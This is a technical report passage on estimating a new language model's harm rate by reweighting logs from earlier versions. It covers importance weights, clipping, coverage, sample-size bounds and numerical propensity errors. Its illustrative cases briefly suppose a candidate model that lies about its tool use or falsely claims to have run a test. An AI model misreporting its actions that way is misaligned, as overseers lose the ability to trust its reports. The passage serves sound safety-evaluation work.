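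Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, advise against weights estimated this way. A log that happens to contain few rare events has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets too much weight, which biases the combined estimate downward. They call this bias especially undesirable when estimating the probability of a rare adverse event. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Estimation in Structured Domains* (2013) gives the general reason, which is that the combined estimate is only guaranteed to be unbiased if the weights are independent of the estimates they multiply.

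To see the size of the bias, suppose five versions all behave exactly like the candidate, and their equally large logs contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 harmful responses. Simple pooling gives an average of 3 per log. Weighting each log by the inverse of its estimated variance gives the harmonic mean, 2.19, so the estimated harm rate is 27% lower. Even with 10 harmful responses expected in each log, the estimate is about 9% too low on average. A log with no harmful responses has an estimated variance of zero and would get infinite weight. If each of the five logs is expected to contain two harmful responses, the chance that at least one contains none is about 52%.

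Fixing the weights in advance avoids this bias. Owen and Zhou propose weighting the kth estimate in proportion to √k when later estimates are more precise. If the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to some power of k between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 12.5% more variance than it would with the best weights. With five equally large logs, the oldest version would get 12% of the weight and the newest 27%. But newer versions don't necessarily give more precise estimates of harm. If safety training made each version less harmful than the last, the oldest log may contain most of the useful cases, yet the rule would give it the least weight.

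For the balance heuristic, rare harm largely removes the problem that opened this section. Its variance is

E_x Σ_y h(x, y) π(y|x)² / Σ_k n_k π_k(y|x) − (1/n²) Σ_k n_k c_k²

Adding a log can only lower the first term, so the variance can rise only if the subtracted term shrinks. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the subtracted term is at most p times the first term, where p is the highest harm rate among the logs already in the pool. If none of them exceeded 1%, another log can raise the variance by at most about 1%. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, every response has a payoff, so the two terms are similar in size and adding a log can raise the variance substantially.

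A developer with three to ten versions can therefore start with the balance heuristic and keep every log whose propensities and labels are sound. Huh and Seo's correction is reasonable to add if the developer already has all the propensities for the harmless responses. It needs only three to ten averages from the harmful cases, and a log with no harmful cases contributes a zero to c. With cross-fitting, badly estimated coefficients make the result noisier without biasing it. But Huh and Seo did not analyse how stable their coefficients are in small samples, and estimating them from a handful of harmful cases per log is much harder than anything they tested.

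If the old versions still run, the developer can also collect more data from the most useful ones. Biswas and Zhu choose each new observation from the logger expected to reduce variance most per unit of cost. For a harm rate, this favours versions that often produce the candidate's harmful responses. But Douglas and Persson (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that concentrating on high-reward actions reduces variance but can miss other actions the new policy may take. For example, logs from a version that often gives weapon instructions may contain no evidence about the candidate's new habit of lying about tool use.

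A release decision also needs an upper limit on the harm rate. In *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, He, Xia and colleagues (2019) prove one that holds with a chosen probability for any fixed weighting of the separate logs. The limit is the estimate plus a margin that grows with the largest possible importance weight and with the average squared weight. For naive pooling of versions A and B, with 1,000 responses in total, the 95% margin is 12.8 percentage points. That is too wide to be useful when the true rate is 2%, partly because the margin also allows for unequal weights on harmless responses.

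### Self-normalised and clipped weights

Two common adjustments change the importance weights themselves. Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of responses:

R̂_sn = Σ_i w_i h_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = π(y_i|x_i) / π_avg(y_i|x_i)

The self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor cancels out. Owen and Zhou note that it has a bias of order 1/n, where n is the number of logged responses, and that every response the candidate could give, including the harmless ones, must have had some chance of being logged.

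He and colleagues classify self-normalising as a control-variate method. In large samples, it subtracts approximately R(π) times the amount by which the average weight exceeds 1. The coefficient R(π) is tiny when harm is rare, and it may not be the best choice. In the example with versions A and B, self-normalising raises the standard error slightly, from 0.267 to 0.276 percentage points.

Experiments on other problems gave mixed results. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports lower error in some settings with very large weights, no significant change in others, and slightly higher error in a few. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found that self-normalising worked better in practice than clipping, and recommends rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of n. When harm is rare,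 passing that test is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, as the first section explained.

Self-normalising also changes the bias that missing support causes. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the self-normalised estimator is then biased even in large samples. Suppose half of the candidate's probability falls on responses that no logger could give, and 4% of those are harmful, compared with 1% of the rest. The true harm rate is 2.5%. The ordinary estimate tends to 0.5%, because it treats the unseen half as harmless. The self-normalised estimate tends to 1%, because it applies the harm rate of the half in the logs to the unseen half.

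Clipping replaces every weight above some limit M with M, to keep a few huge weights from dominating the estimate. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) uses it because propensities near zero can put the unclipped estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) warns that very large weights also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable, because averages may be far from normally distributed.

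Since h is never negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. The bias is

E[R̂_clip] − R(π) = −E_avg[ max(w − M, 0) · h ]

In advertising, where h would be a click, limiting the weights makes a new system look worse than it is, which is usually the cautious error. For a harm rate, it makes the candidate look safer than it is. The bias comes from harmful responses that the candidate gives much more often than the old versions did, which are the most important ones to find before release. In the earlier example where the log came from a safer model, each harmful response had a weight of 20, so a limit of 5 would reduce the expected estimate from 2% to 0.5%.

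Pooling already restrains the weights without adding bias. With K logs of equal size, a balanced weight is at most K times the smallest weight the response would have under any single logger. If clipping still seems necessary, the developer can clip the harmless responses instead and subtract their total from 1:

R̂_upper = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i min(w_i, M) · (1 − h_i)

With exact propensities, the expected value of this estimate is never below the true harm rate, even where support is missing. In the safer-logger example, the expected value is exactly 2%, because no harmless response has a weight above 5. The gap between this estimate and the ordinary clipped one is 1 minus the average clipped weight. If clipping or missing support removes 1% of the candidate's probability, the gap is one percentage point, which is 100 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

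## Whether the old versions ever gave the new model's responses

An analyst who clips the weights can later raise the limit, but no weighting can recover responses that are missing from the logs. Support requires only that a response have a non-zero probability, so it doesn't guarantee that the response appears in the logs. If an old version would give some harmful response with probability 10^-40, no log that a company could collect from it would contain that response. For text, overlap is much harder to meet than support.

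### Propensities of exactly zero

A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small. If the loggers sampled from that full distribution, support would hold for every possible response. But operators often exclude improbable tokens to keep the text coherent. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines it, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The formula for all such methods in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) divides each kept token's probability by the total for the kept tokens and sets every other token's probability to exactly 0.

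Suppose a logger would begin its answer to some request with "I" 90% of the time, "Sure" 6% and "Here" 4%, but uses top-p sampling with p set to 0.95. "I" and "Sure" together reach 96%, so sampling keeps only those two and rescales their probabilities to 93.75% and 6.25%. The logger then never begins an answer with "Here". If the candidate begins 30% of its answers that way, the log can't contain any of them, including the harmful ones.

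If the logger's sampling excluded even one token in a response, the whole response has a propensity of zero, so small exclusions compound over long responses. For example, a logger might have used top-p sampling, while the candidate has identical parameters but will run without it. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each step, the logger could have produced only about 5% of the candidate's 300-token responses (0.99^300). Unless harmful responses are more or less likely than others to contain excluded tokens, the reweighted estimate then approaches about a twentieth of the true harm rate as the logs grow.

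The average weight in that example would be about 0.05 instead of 1, which is a clear warning only because truncation excluded responses of every kind. If truncation excludes only one opening, which the candidate uses for harmful answers in 1 of 10,000 responses, the expected average weight is 0.9999, and the difference from 1 is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Giving the new model the same top-p setting as the old versions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The tokens that top-p keeps depend on each model's own probabilities, so a token that training made more likely can be kept for the new model but cut for an old version. If at least one old version sampled without truncation, every response the new model can give had some chance of appearing in the pooled logs. But if that version supplied only a small share of the pool, the responses that only it could give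 will have large weights.

### A misbehaviour that no earlier version had

A developer can look up the truncation settings but can't use any setting to detect a habit that only the candidate's training created, such as the calculator hacking described in a later section.

Suppose the candidate lies about its tool use in 1 of 1,000 responses, the loggers did so in 1 of 10 million, and the company pools a million logged responses. The pool contains 0.1 such lies on average. About 90% of such pools contain none, and the estimate from those pools is zero. If the pool does contain one, its weight will be around 10,000, and the estimate will be 1%, ten times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, since its estimates are correct on average across many pools, but a developer with a single pool will get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

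Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. If the earlier versions' harm rate is q, the number of harmful responses among n logged responses follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate is exactly zero with probability (1 − q)^n. The estimate can be reliable only if nq is large, even if the analyst knows the propensities exactly.

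The gap is harder to see when one label covers several kinds of harm. Suppose the candidate also gives weapon instructions in 1 of 1,000 responses, just as the older versions did. The pool contains about 1,000 such cases with weights near 1. The estimate will usually be close to 1 in 1,000, which is half the true rate. Its apparent standard error will be only about 3% of the estimate.

### The weight of a whole response

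Even without any new habit, two versions seldom agree closely on a long text. The importance weight of a response with T tokens is a product of T ratios:

w(x, y) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_k(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, face the same product when they train a model on responses that a slightly earlier checkpoint wrote, and point out that its variance grows exponentially with T. One of the existing remedies they discuss takes the T-th root of the weight. That can be acceptable in training, where the weights only have to steer the updates. For a harm rate it defeats the purpose: a weight of 22,000 on a 500-token response becomes 1.02, so the estimate returns to the old harm frequency.

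The usual measure of disagreement between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_k) over the candidate's own responses. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a 500-token response has a divergence of 10 nats at 0.02 nats per token and 50 nats at 0.1 nats per token.

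*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore requires about 22,000 logged responses, and 50 nats requires about 5 × 10^21, which would take a company logging a billion responses a day 14 billion years to collect.

The theorem applies only if the old versions could have given every response the candidate can give. How close the required number of responses is to exp(KL) depends on how much log w varies across the candidate's responses. If s is the typical size of that variation, exp(KL) multiplied by a factor of order e^s is enough, and exp(KL) divided by such a factor is too few. For text, s is not small. When log w is approximately normal, its variance must be twice the KL divergence, so s is about 4.5 at 10 nats. Multiplying and dividing exp(KL) by e^s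 then gives a range from 250 to 1.9 million responses. At 50 nats the range is from 2 × 10^17 to 10^26. Even the low end is larger than any real log, so the uncertainty makes no practical difference.

Under the same normal approximation, the ordinary variance formula gives an even larger requirement of about 485 million responses at 10 nats, just to reduce the standard error to the size of the quantity being estimated. Chatterjee and Diaconis regard the variance as a poor measure of accuracy in such cases, because extremely rare, extremely large weights can dominate it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also derives a requirement of about exp(KL). It suggests tempering, which means moving from one distribution to the other in small steps, but a developer with fixed logs cannot do this.

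A log that is too small for its divergence usually makes the candidate look safer than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the lower limit on sample size for the average weight, whose true value is 1. Well below the required sample size, the average will probably fall below 1, because the log lacks the responses that would raise it. They prove the same for the probability of a rare event.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, ran a simulation that shows this happening with exact weights. Their "responses" were points in five dimensions, which the old and new models drew from bell curves a chosen distance apart. Ignoring a slight truncation of the curves, one can work out the divergence from that distance. They drew 1,000 labelled points per run and repeated each setting 200 times:

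| Divergence in nats | exp(KL) | 95th percentile of the average weight (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.373 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 2.719 |
| 18 | 7 × 10^7 | 0.177 |
| 32 | 8 × 10^13 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.0000 |

At 18 nats and above, at least 95% of the runs gave an average weight far below 1. At 50 nats, the reweighted estimates were practically zero every time. Their spread was also practically zero, so an analyst who judged precision by the spread would have thought the estimates very precise.

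### The same calculation for harmful responses only

For a harm rate, the divergence of the candidate's responses in general is beside the point, since harmless responses add nothing to the estimate. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for rare events, the exponent is the divergence between the candidate's harmful cases and the log as a whole. Write π^H for the distribution of the candidate's harmful cases, prompt and response together, and π_avg^H for that of the harmful cases in the logs. An identity that Beh and colleagues prove for any sampling distribution then gives

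KL(π^H ‖ π_avg) = log(1/q) + KL(π^H ‖ π_avg^H)

The first term measures how rare harm was in the logs, and the second measures how much the new model's harmful responses differ from the logged ones. If the old versions gave the same harmful responses in the same proportions as the new model, the second term is zero. The log then only has to be large compared with 1/q, even if the harmless responses have drifted by 50 nats. But if harm occurred in 1 of 10,000 logged responses and the harmful responses have drifted by 10 nats, the log must contain about 220 million responses, rather than the 22,000 that the drift alone would require.

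Beh and colleagues also replace the rough threshold with an exact condition. A harmful response drawn from the candidate has a weight w against the log, and n new responses from the candidate would contain n·R(π) harmful cases on average. The relative error of the reweighted estimate goes to zero if and only if w/(n·R(π)) goes to zero for almost all such draws. With a million logged responses and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, n·R(π) is 100, so the candidate's typical harmful response needs a weight far below 100. If its weight is 22,000, the log probably doesn't contain it, and one copy would by itself produce an estimate 220 times the true rate.

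The exact condition is useful when responses vary a lot in length. Suppose half the candidate's harm comes in answers of 25 tokens and half in answers of 500, and the divergence is 0.1 nats per token. The typical weights are then about 12 for the short answers and e^50 for the long ones. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a log of a million responses is enough to measure the short half reasonably well but misses the long half altogether, so the estimate is about half the true rate. The average divergence of 26 nats would suggest a requirement of 250 billion responses, but no average can represent both kinds of answer, which is why the simpler theorem requires log w to stay close to its mean.

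Reweighting is therefore most likely to work when a short output determines whether harm occurred. If the harm is an unauthorised tool call of five tokens, a divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to only 0.5 nats.

### How far apart versions are

The figures of 0.02 and 0.1 nats per token are illustrations. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured divergences, in bits per byte, between models that differ in training checkpoint, random seed or size, and between models before and after fine-tuning. It describes 0.1 bits per byte as a substantial change between checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart but a minor difference between models of different types.

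At roughly four bytes per token, a 500-token response has 2,000 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte comes to 200 bits, or 139 nats, which corresponds to a sample size of about 10^60. The two illustrative figures convert to 0.007 and 0.036 bits per byte, both well below 0.1. The comparison is loose because the study used the log-likelihoods that models assign to a common set of texts. A chat model after safety training concentrates its probability on fewer responses, and its divergence from the previous release could be smaller or larger than 0.1 bits per byte. No developer appears to have published this divergence for two successive releases.

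A developer with access to the models can estimate how far the new model diverges from the pool of old versions without any harm labels. The developer generates a few thousand responses from the new model, computes their probabilities under each old version, and averages log(π/π_avg). If testers have already provoked some harmful responses from the new model, the developer can also compute the weights of those responses and compare them with n·R(π) for a plausible harm rate. Provoked responses may not be typical of the harm in ordinary use, but weights in the billions would be enough to conclude that the old versions' logs don't cover the new model's harmful responses.

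A check for whether the old versions ever gave the new model's responses has to start from those responses, because the log contains only what the old versions wrote. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance estimated from the sample itself, and the simulation above shows why.

### What pooling can do about it

The pooled mixture is an average of the loggers' propensities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It is also a sum of non-negative terms, so it can't be smaller than any single α_k π_k. For every response, therefore,

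min_k π/π_k ≤ π/π_avg ≤ min_k π/(α_k π_k)

The right-hand side, which the previous section gave for logs of equal size, protects against a bad log as long as some other version gave the response reasonably often and supplied a fair share of the pool. Taking logarithms and averaging over the candidate's responses gives

KL(π ‖ π_avg) ≤ min_k [KL(π ‖ π_k) + log(1/α_k)]

Suppose five versions supplied equal shares of the pool and their divergences from the candidate are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 nats. The pool's divergence is at most 10 + log 5, or 11.6 nats. That corresponds to 110,000 responses, of which 22,000 come from the closest version, the same number it would have needed alone. Adding the four more distant logs doesn't increase the number needed from the closest version, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it reduces that number either. If the closest version were new and had supplied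 only 1% of the pool, getting 22,000 responses from it would require a pool of 2.2 million.

The pool can do better than the single version closest to the new model when different versions cover different harms, as in the previous section's example of weapon instructions and false accounts of tool use. The minimum on the right of the first formula applies to each response separately, so each kind of harm gets the weight allowed by the version that covers it best.

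If every old version assigned a response less than a millionth of the probability that the new model assigns it, the response's weight is above a million, however many old versions there are. Adding another log of the same kind supplies more responses but leaves π_avg unchanged. Another old version reduces the weights only if it resembles the new model in some way that the others don't.

### A test on 4,961 prompts

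In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested reweighting on ordinary chat responses. They took 5,000 opening prompts in English from Chatbot Arena, a site where users talk to anonymous models, and dropped 39 for which they lacked usable token probabilities. All the logs came from Llama 3.3 70B. There were four candidates: a clone that differed only in its random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the 70B model with different instructions, and a version meant to give poor, confusing answers. All five configurations answered every prompt, so the estimates could be compared with each candidate's true result.

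GPT-5 and a cheaper model both scored every response for quality. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the cheaper model's scores on a sample of GPT-5's scores, then compared 13 estimators over 25 combinations of sample size and number of GPT-5 scores, with 50 repetitions of each. Their main measure was how often an estimator put two configurations in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

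Ordinary self-normalised reweighting ranked 38% of the pairs correctly. The researchers stabilised the weights by replacing them with rising or falling functions of the easily computed quality score. For the three candidates that differed from the logger, this raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%. Ranking accuracy only reached 47%. Direct estimates, which used new responses from each candidate and no weights, ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, as did a doubly robust estimator, which combined new responses with the reweighted log.

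| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Logged responses in the candidate's typical region | Reported increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 times |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 times |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 times |

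The stabilised weights probably failed because they were nearly equal. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights typically differ from 1 by only about 22%. Every candidate then gets an estimate close to the logger's average score, and the order of the candidates depends largely on noise. The errors fit this explanation. With the unhelpful version left out, the remaining configurations had similar quality, and stabilised reweighting had an average error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.026 for the direct estimates. An analyst who looked only at that error would have thought the two methods equally good. If weights like these were used to estimate a harm rate, the result would be close to the old version's harm frequency.

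Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage, which they define as the share of logged responses that fall in a candidate's "typical region." A response is in this region if the average log-probability the candidate assigns to its tokens meets a cutoff, set so that 90% of the candidate's own responses qualify. For the three candidates that differed from the logging model, coverage was only 19% to 49%. The researchers advise against relying on logs when coverage is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 responses.

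A low figure is a bad sign, but a high one is only weak evidence that the logs cover the candidate's responses. The definition sets only an upper limit on surprise, so a log full of short, predictable answers could produce a high figure without containing anything like the candidate's longer responses. The harmful responses may also be a tiny part of the typical region or lie outside it, so a high figure doesn't show that the logs cover them.

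### The coverage bound, and what happens to it when labels are fixed

Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error from the same idea. Let the region hold a share α of the candidate's responses and β of the logger's. Then

standard error ≥ (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²) · σ/√n

Here 1 + χ² is the factor by which unequal weights reduce the effective sample size inside the region, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for any fixed response in the region. The proof splits the variance of a weighted score into two parts, one from noise in the score when the prompt and response stay the same and the other from differences between responses. It drops the second part, which can't be negative, and keeps only the region's contribution to the first.

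With α at 0.9, the measured coverage makes the first factor 1.3 for the candidate with different instructions, 1.8 for the unhelpful one and 2.1 for the larger model. The paper reports that the standard error grows by a factor of 24 to 61, so most of the increase must come from uneven weights inside the typical region. That also explains why the candidate with the best coverage has the largest increase. The share of logged responses in the region is therefore a poor summary of the problem, even on the paper's own account.

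The bound is uninformative for the harm rate as this report defines it. The label h(x, y) is a fixed function of the prompt and response, so σ is zero and the lower bound on the standard error is also zero. GPT-5's scores did contain some noise because it ran at a temperature of 1, but the researchers didn't score any response twice, so they couldn't measure that noise.

All the uncertainty about a fixed label is in the part of the variance that the proof drops. It can be calculated exactly by taking the harmful responses themselves as the region. Then α is R(π), β is the logs' harm rate q, and for n independent draws from the log

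(standard error / R(π))² = (1/n) · [(1 + χ²)/q − 1]

A fixed label removes the bound, but the estimate can still be imprecise. With a million responses and q at 1 in 10,000, the standard error is 10% of the harm rate if the old and new harmful responses have the same distribution. If the weights among the harmful cases are uneven enough to make 1 + χ² equal to 100, the standard error is as large as the harm rate.

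### Overlap or faulty propensities

Poor overlap can't fully explain the 47%. The clone was the same model as the logger, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%. Its effective sample size was instead 26%, which points to errors in the computed propensities, the subject of the next section. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the effects of these errors from those of poor overlap.

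A simulation with exact propensities drew sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a small, medium or large difference between the new policy and the old. For the medium and large differences, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400. The reweighted estimate's error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the direct estimate's error stayed at about 0.01. Coverage stayed above 70% beyond 100 tokens only for the smallest difference.

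The score in this simulation depended only on the first token, apart from noise. A weight based on that token would have been accurate at any response length, so the ratios for later tokens only added variance. Real harm labels can depend on the whole text, so an analyst can't simply leave out the later ratios. But if a refusal or agreement in the opening words largely decides the label, full-response weights contain a lot of avoidable noise.

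### Evidence from several models' logs

No published study appears to pool logs from several versions of a language model to estimate a harm rate. Landesberg and Narayan used one logger and measured quality, on a scale where typical scores were around 0.75. Their candidates also weren't successive releases of one product. Successive releases might be closer to each other than a 70B model is to a 405B one.

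The nearest published work is by Xiang and colleagues. In one experiment, they pooled responses from Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B into a single log and used 1,400 human-labelled comparisons from it to estimate how often people would prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to an opponent's. The true figure was 84.3%. Importance sampling missed it by 27 percentage points on average, and a doubly robust estimator missed it by 12.5. Token probabilities were unavailable, so they estimated the weights with a classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these estimators would perform on a pool with exact propensities.

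Instead of using propensities, their own method converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It weights the labelled responses so that, as a group, they lie as near as possible to new, unlabelled responses from the candidate. Automated judges score the new responses, and the weighted human labels are used to correct the judges' average error. The resulting estimate missed the true figure by 8.8 or 10.3 points, depending on how the researchers combined the judges. Those errors were smaller than those of the alternatives they tried, but far too large to estimate a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

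Embeddings don't guarantee overlap either. In that experiment, the typical distance from one of Claude's responses to the nearest labelled response was almost six times the distance to the nearest other response from Claude. In a second experiment, on Chatbot Arena data with a single logger, the two distances were about equal, and the method's estimates were off by 1 to 5 points.

The method also assumes that the judges' errors change smoothly with the embedding. That is reasonable for preferences, which rarely depend on a single detail, but less so for harms. Two sets of chemical instructions can have nearly the same embedding even though only one would work, and a false claim to have run a test can have exactly the same wording as a true one.

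## Whether the propensities are really known

In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the clone had an effective sample size of 26%, which suggests that computed propensities can be wrong even when the logger and the candidate are the same model. Agarwal and colleagues considered known propensities a mild assumption. Whether it is mild here depends on how much of each old version's configuration the company kept.

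### What fixes a response's propensity

Developers seldom publish what their production logs contain. The middle column describes what a log kept for ordinary product purposes would probably hold.

| What affects the propensity | Is it in an ordinary log? | Can the developer rebuild it after retiring the version? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only as a version name | Yes, with the exact checkpoint |
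| System prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) | Often only as a template name | Yes, if the company kept dated copies and any text inserted for the user |
| Temperature and truncation | Usually in a separate configuration file | Yes, if the file has a dated history |
| Tool results | Usually, though long ones may be cut short | No, if the web page or database has changed |
| Safety filters that replace text | The text the user saw, but not always the original | The filter perhaps, but not a discarded original |
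| Quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) and serving software | Rarely | Partly, with the same software and hardware |
| Routing between models | Often the model that answered, seldom the odds of choosing another | Only with the old router and its inputs |

Two deployments with the same weights but different system prompts are different loggers. If the log records only "version 4" and the system prompt changed twice that month, the analyst has to find out which prompt was used for each response.

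Temperature divides the model's raw token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. If one token has a 20% chance at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 80%, lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduces the 20% to 15%. An analyst who rescores a response generated at 0.8 as if the temperature were 1 would therefore overestimate that token's propensity by a third. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, generated responses at temperature 1 without top-p sampling so that they could compare the recorded and recomputed probabilities directly.

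Tool results need different treatment because the model didn't write them. If a search engine would return the same results to the candidate and the logger, their probability cancels in the importance weight, so the analyst leaves those tokens out of the product but still needs them as context. If the log omits half of a web page, the analyst can't correctly compute the probability of anything the model wrote after reading it.

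A filter that replaces harmful text with a stock refusal gives that text a propensity of zero in the log of what users saw. The model's probability for the text may have been well above zero, so the company should keep the original output if it wants to estimate the candidate's unfiltered harm rate. Other filters make the model generate new drafts until one passes. If such a filter rejects 90% of the drafts for a certain prompt, each draft that would pass is ten times as likely to reach the user as the model's probability implies. Rescoring with the model alone would make the weight ten times too large.

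A router chooses which of several models answers a prompt. If it chooses at random, the propensity of a response is the average of the models' probabilities of writing it, weighted by each model's chance of receiving that prompt. Using the models' overall shares of the traffic instead can give the wrong propensity. Suppose one model gets every coding prompt and supplies half the log. For a coding response, that model should count for 100% of the average. Counting it for 50% would double the weight of any response the other model would almost never write.

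### Scoring a stored response

To compute the probability of a stored response, the analyst runs the old version over it token by token, as in the computation for the balance heuristic, adjusts each token's probability for temperature and truncation, and multiplies the results. The product must include the probability of the marker that ends the response. Otherwise it is the total probability of all responses that begin with this text.

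The log should hold the original tokens as well as the text. The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, so an analyst who tokenizes it again may score a sequence the model never produced. If two versions use different vocabularies, the probability that one assigns to the other's text is strictly a sum over all possible splits, although one split usually accounts for most of it.

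Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning routinely do this calculation. They generate responses with an inference engine, which is fast serving software, and recompute the probabilities in separate training software with the same weights. The two sets of probabilities should match, but they don't. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared the inference engine vLLM with the Hugging Face library on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the tokens vLLM generated, the recomputed log-probability was lower by an average of 0.00038 to 0.00074 nats per token.

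Both programs used BF16, a coarse number format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.008. The programs round at different points and add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. Ke and colleagues also note that some engines store intermediate results at lower precision to save memory.

Errors on single tokens can be much larger than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences close to 1 nat for some tokens, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. The errors are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rescored about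 12 million tokens each from a conventional model and a mixture-of-experts model. They measured the change in log-odds, where a drop of 1 turns a 50% probability into 27% and a 99% probability into 97%. Shifts larger than 1 affected 0.028% of tokens in the conventional model and 1.13% in the mixture-of-experts model. At the mixture-of-experts rate, a 500-token response would contain five or six such shifts.

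### One engine, several probabilities

The same engine can also give different probabilities at different times. An engine processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. In an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies changing server load as the main reason commercial models answer identical requests differently. Some software removes this effect, but *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that operators often turn it off to gain speed.

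In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times alongside other prompts. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. But importance weights depend on relative changes. If a token's probability falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the absolute change is negligible but the response's propensity halves. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores varied by similar amounts at every probability level, which implies that the relative errors are largest for improbable tokens. A safety-trained version probably has to produce some improbable tokens before it writes anything harmful, so the harmful responses may have the least reliable propensities in the log.

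New chips, drivers or software libraries can also change the numerical results, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which adds that OpenAI gives customers a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. A fingerprint can show that a configuration changed, but it isn't enough to rebuild the old one. *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a set of second-hand notes by phonism, gives a mismatch of 0.0005 to 0.001 on NVIDIA's H20 chip and 0.01 to 1 on its A100. If those figures are even roughly right, retiring the old hardware could matter more than retiring the old software.

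Developers can avoid most of this if they plan for it. Ke and colleagues measured no mismatch when generation and rescoring used the same implementation, with arithmetic that didn't depend on batch size. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with exact agreement between two different programs. Qi and colleagues recommend the FP16 format, which has eight times the precision of BF16. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top token's probability typically varied across batch sizes by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with BF16 and by 0.03 to 0.07 with FP16. For mixture-of-experts models, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) recommends recording which sub-networks the engine used and forcing the same choices during rescoring. These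 measures don't help with logs collected before a company adopted them.

A simpler precaution is to store each token's log-probability when it is sampled, as Yu and colleagues require for their method. If the stored values account for temperature and truncation, they give the correct denominator for reweighting a response against the version that generated it. The pooled mixture also needs the response's probabilities under the other K − 1 versions, which still have to come from rescoring.

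### A small error over 500 tokens

Random errors partly cancel over a long response, but a systematic one compounds. A model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so an error can't lower all of them. It can, however, consistently lower the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the log:

| Error in each logged token's recomputed probability | Recomputed propensity of 500 tokens, as a fraction of the true one | Effect on the importance weight |
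|---|---|---|
| 0.01% too low | 0.95 | 1.05 times too large |
| 0.1% too low | 0.61 | 1.65 times too large |
| 1% too low | 0.0066 | 152 times too large |

With a single log and an error of 0.1% per token, the estimate for a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 1.65 in 10,000.

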